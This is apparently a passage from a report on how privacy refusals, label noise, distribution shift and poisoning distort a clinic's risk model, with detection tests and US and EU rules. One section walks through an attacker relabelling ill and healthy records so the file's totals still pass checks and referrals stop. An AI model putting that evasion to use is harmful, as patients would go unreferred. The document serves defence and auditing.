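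With weights chosen using 1,000 labelled images from each test set, the soups averaged 64.2% accuracy on the eight ImageNet tests, about eight points above either ordinary or adversarial training. In further tests, about 100 images were enough to choose good weights. But most of the eight-point gain required a different soup for each kind of image. The best single soup averaged 59.5%, slightly below the 60.1% of AdvProp, which trains one network on both ordinary and attacked images. The comparison measured accuracy on shifted images, so it doesn't show whether the same soups would withstand attacks.

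Soups can also defend against several types of attack, though less well than a network trained on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the best soup classified 42.0% of images correctly whichever of three types of attack was used. A network trained on the most damaging of the three attacks for each image reached 47.2%.

Recent guarantees cover some pairs of threats. For example, Li and colleagues' 2025 method covers poisoning followed by a distribution shift, and Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework covers a planted trigger and its later use.

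Some poisoning certificates also cover privacy refusals, but the number of refusals they allow for is far too small. With 51 models voting, the clinic's certificate allowed for at most 20 missing records, whereas an opt-out rate of about 5%, as in England, would remove 500.

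## Telling the threats apart in a deployed system

Suppose the clinic's latest file shows that about 42% of marker carriers are ill. If the true risk is 60%, the apparent risk would be 42.9% if 40% of ill patients and 80% of well ones consented to the use of their records, and 42% if everyone consented but the doctors missed 30% of illnesses. With 1,120 carriers in the file, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so we can't tell from the records which of these happened.

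If selection caused the error, the clinic should double the odds of illness, from 480:640 to 960:640, which gives a risk of 60%. If missed diagnoses caused it, the clinic should divide the risk by 0.7. By coincidence, the wrong repair would still bring the carriers' estimated risk to about 60%, but it would estimate other patients' risk at 3.7% or 6.8% instead of 5%. The clinic can't know the factors 2 and 0.7 until it knows what to measure. If a new treatment had lowered the carriers' risk to 42%, either repair would wrongly restart referrals.

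The clinic can narrow down the cause by comparing the number of records with the 10,000 patients it invited and by re-examining carriers recorded as healthy.

| Cause | Records in the file | Result of re-examining "healthy" carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients consent half as often | 7,360 | None ill |
| Doctors miss 30% of illnesses | 10,000 | 31% ill |
| Treatment lowers carriers' risk to 42% | 10,000 | None ill |
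| Attacker adds 800 false records of healthy carriers | 10,800 | Half can't be found |

Neither check is enough alone, and even together they leave some doubt. A file with 7,360 records shows that people are missing, but 42.9% would still be the carriers' true risk if consent depended only on the marker. Several causes can also occur at once, so the clinic should finish both checks even if the first finds a problem.

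Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well but call for different repairs. In medical images, groups of patients may differ in how a disease looks, how common it is or how accurately it is labelled. One of their examples of inaccurate labelling is a language model that labels scans from written reports and does better in some languages than in others. Choosing a repair therefore requires knowing how the data were produced.

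### Comparing the file with outside totals

The easiest test is to compare the file with totals from a census, a disease registry or the clinic's own appointment list. Here it would show that 2,640 patients are missing and that carriers make up 15.2% of the file instead of 20%.

Liu and colleagues, who derived the upper bound on a medical model's loss, note that such sources often fully cover only a few basic variables, like age, sex and income. A fully representative sample of medical records may cost too much or conflict with privacy rules. The lack of one can matter a great deal, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, which Liu and colleagues cite. Its developers trained it on data from three US healthcare systems, and critics later faulted its performance elsewhere.

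A file can match the totals and still be unsound. Missed diagnoses change neither the number of patients nor the share with the marker, and a file with the right mix of ages can still lack the people who are ill. A total for the illness itself is more useful. The clinic has 1,600 ill patients if consent depended on illness, but only about 1,060 if it depended on the marker. A disease registry could show which figure is right, unless it relied on the same doctors' diagnoses.

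### Comparing training inputs with current ones

Another test is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from current ones. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy on held-out examples means the classifier has found no difference. The table shows the best accuracy a classifier could reach using only the marker.

| Situation | Classifier's accuracy | Does the clinic's model make the wrong decision about carriers? |
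|---|---|---|
| New hospital with twice as many carriers | 60% | No |
| Later year with twice as much illness | 55% | No |
| Ill patients consent half as often | 52% | Yes |
| Doctors miss 30% of illnesses | 50% | Yes |
| Treatment halves carriers' risk | 50% | Yes |

In these examples, the changes that are easiest to detect do the least harm. An alarm from this test is a reason to collect some labels, but it doesn't measure how badly the model is doing.

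Also, the classifier can detect a missing group only if the inputs reveal who belongs to it. Jones and Glocker measured this by training networks to recognise patients' sex, age, race or skin type from medical images. The ROC-AUC for sex was at least 0.98 on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina. If many women withheld their records, comparing X-rays would probably reveal it, but comparing retinal photographs might not.

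### Checking the labels

Expert relabelling measures label noise directly. If doctors missed 30% of illnesses, a random sample of 100 patients would contain about five wrong labels, while a sample of 100 carriers recorded as healthy would contain about 31. If the experts found no illness among those 100 carriers, the clinic could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such carriers were ill. However, relabelling provides no information about people who are not in the file.

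The sample also has to show which kinds of records are mislabelled. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compares a language model's labels for remote jobs with employers' own entries. With the model's labels, the estimated effect of a job being remote was 0.086, against a true figure of 0.150. Correcting only the remote jobs the model had missed raised the estimate to 0.153, while correcting only the jobs it had wrongly labelled as remote lowered it to 0.077. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed and one third from how many it missed.

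Mislabelling within one group also does more harm when the model can recognise that group. Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then tested the resulting models on correct labels. They found no significant loss of accuracy where the ROC-AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. In those cases, the model had to use much the same rule for everyone, so correct labels from other patients outweighed the errors. Where the group was easier to recognise, the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for it, and accuracy for its members fell more.

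Experts also make mistakes, especially when they see few positive cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which labellers missed more positive cases when 20% of the cases were positive than when 50% were, and so did models trained on their labels. An expert who knows that every patient in a sample is recorded as healthy may expect to find little, so the clinic should hide the recorded diagnoses from the expert and mix in patients recorded as ill.

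### Waiting for outcomes

The clinic can also wait to see who becomes seriously ill. This can reveal a failure whatever its cause, and it can cover people missing from the training data if the clinic is allowed to use their outcomes. But the evidence comes after the harm, and treatment can obscure it, since a referred patient who recovers may seem not to have needed the referral.

A study of heart patients shows how much can be learned from later outcomes. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. All the ECGs used for training came from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test of their arteries. The networks predicted who would then need a stent or bypass surgery, with a ROC-AUC of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients.

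Untested patients have no such result, so Schubert and colleagues checked whether these patients had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. For this outcome, the networks' ROC-AUC was 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

The proposed explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for the invasive test only if symptoms or blood results worry them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore accompany hidden disease, and a network learns to treat it as a warning sign. Most untested patients with normal ECGs have no such symptoms, so the warning is false for them.

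To test this, Schubert and colleagues trained more models on patients in Chongqing, China, each to predict one kind of heart disease, and applied them to the untested American patients. With a model for blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, the rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. With a model for unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

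The tested and untested groups had different outcome measures, which may partly explain the original networks' failure. But the blocked-artery model had a ROC-AUC of 0.709 for the same 30-day events, so the ECGs contained useful information about them. In a simulation, weighting patients by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Adding the doctors' other information to the weights prevented it, but a designer seldom has that information.

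### Why a biased test set hides the same people

Designers usually split one file at random into training and test data, so people who withhold their data are missing from both. If ill patients consent half as often as healthy ones, referring nobody is wrong for 8.7% of patients in the clinic's file but 16% of all patients. Referring carriers is wrong for 10.9% of patients in the file and 12% of all patients. The test therefore understates both error rates and makes the worse rule look better than the other.

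Test data that share the training data's bias can make a good repair look harmful. Jones and Glocker prove a version of this for methods that stop a model from using information about group membership. If the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, any such method that removes something an ordinary model would have used also loses useful information. The method's benefit can appear only on data without the original bias.

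The clinic could get a better test by referring 100 randomly chosen carriers, whatever the model predicts. As with the preventive treatment, 100 diagnoses would be enough to tell a true risk of 60% from one of 42%, as long as patients who withheld their records let the clinic count their results.

### Looking for attackers

None of these tests checks for weakness to altered inputs. To find it, testers who know the system, including its defences, have to try to defeat it. They can show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has done it.

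To tell the threats apart, the clinic needs to know where each record came from and who has changed it. Comparing the model's input with the laboratory's original reading would expose an altered input, and a log of changes would show who had relabelled or deleted a patient's record. Logs don't catch honest mistakes, because a missed diagnosis looks like any other entry by an authorised doctor. They also fail if the attacker can edit them or use a doctor's account.

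Statistical tests are weaker against an attacker who knows what they measure. Suppose the clinic checks that its file has 10,000 patients, 2,000 carriers and 1,600 ill people. An attacker who relabelled 201 ill carriers as healthy would lower the last figure to 1,399 and fail the check. But if the attacker also relabelled 201 healthy non-carriers as ill, all three totals would match, and the carriers' apparent risk would still be 49.95%, just low enough to stop referrals. A classifier that compares the file's inputs with current ones would also miss the attack, because only the labels would have changed.

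The clinic could add a check on the illness rate among carriers, but the attacker could then target a smaller group that the clinic doesn't monitor, such as carriers from one district. Random re-examination is harder to evade because the attacker can't know which patients the clinic will choose. Even so, an attacker who wants to hide a single patient may evade every test except a comparison with the original reading.

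### How official texts divide the threats

The US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks. It classifies them by the stage at which they happen, the type of AI system, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, evasion counts as an integrity violation, meaning the attacker makes the model give wrong answers. Poisoning can violate integrity or make a model generally unreliable. Privacy attacks extract information, such as whether a person's record was in the training data.

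"Privacy" in that taxonomy therefore means protecting data from an attacker. The taxonomy excludes flaws that arise without an attacker, so it doesn't cover people who withhold their own records, ordinary diagnostic errors or natural shifts. The guidance is also voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act covers both accidents and attacks, mainly in two articles on high-risk systems. *Article 10*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must examine where the data came from, how people labelled them, what biases they may contain and any gaps that matter. *Recital 67*, an introductory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explicitly applies this standard to the labels too.

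The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a similar division in machine-learning research between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs.

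| Threat | US taxonomy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-driven selection | Not covered | Article 10: representative data, gaps |
| Accidental label noise | Not covered | Article 10: labelling, errors |
| Adversarial perturbation | Evasion | Article 15(5): adversarial examples |
| Poisoning | Poisoning | Article 15(5): data poisoning |
| Natural distribution shift | Not covered | Article 10(4): setting of use; Article 15(1) and (4): consistent performance, resilience |
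| Extracting personal data from a model | Privacy attacks | Article 15(5): confidentiality attacks |

The same wrong diagnosis can fall under Article 10 or Article 15(5), depending on who entered it and why, so a developer may need the change log to know which rule applies. "Sufficiently representative" is also hard to interpret, because a dataset can match the population in age and sex and still produce wrong risk estimates if ill people refused to share their data more often than healthy people did.

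Neither article's requirements apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

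The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. Article 10(5) had let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. Article 4a already applies, so developers can look for bias before their other duties begin.

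### Measuring who is missing

To learn whether ill patients refuse more often, the clinic needs to know how many of the patients who refused are ill, but their health may be what they wanted to keep private. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, discusses the same conflict as one between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. These conditions protect people but also limit what an organisation can measure. A clinic could not simply send its sensitive records to an outside registry for matching. After deleting them, it might be unable to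 check whether a later change in its patients had brought the bias back. The article doesn't mention people who have refused, and data protection law continues to apply.

The first argument for privacy is that a refusal means little if an organisation may look at the data anyway to see who refused. The EU data protection authorities also hold that exceptions must stay narrow because EU law prohibits the use of sensitive data in principle, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Data collected for a good purpose can also be misused. Mourby (2025), in *The 'DPIA+'*, describes a Dutch welfare system that illegally treated ethnicity as a sign of dishonesty and wrongly marked people as likely fraudsters. Even with data on ethnicity, a developer may be unable to build a system that doesn't discriminate, as IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception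 to the GDPR* notes.

Measurement matters because the people missing from the data may also be the ones harmed by the model's mistakes. If ill patients consent half as often, the clinic refers none of its 1,600 ill patients, including those who consented. Mourby argues that data protection law already requires organisations to consider fairness and discrimination in advance, and that British equality law requires public bodies to investigate. The NHS Covid-19 Data Store helped to predict where hospitals would need resources, but its published privacy assessment records no consideration of bias in the data. Mourby cautions that officials may have considered it without writing it down.

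In January 2026, the data protection authorities supported the aim of simplifying the AI Act but asked for stronger safeguards, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026). They wanted to allow the use of sensitive data only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious", according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. The final law instead allows it for biases "likely to affect" health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, which may be a lower threshold.

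The severity of the conflict depends on what the organisation needs to know. The clinic can count how many patients refused without looking at anyone's medical record. To find out whether consent depended on illness or on the marker, it needs only one more number, the count of ill people among the 2,640 who refused. That count is 960 in the first case and about 420 in the second. A differentially private count with ε = 0.1 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 14, far too little to obscure the difference. No patient's record could change the probability of any published result by more than about 11%.

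Even this count requires someone to process the health records of people who refused, and some of them would object to that however little the count revealed. Hospital policy in Geneva ruled the count out. A company that never treated the people who refused has no such records, so it can only ask them.
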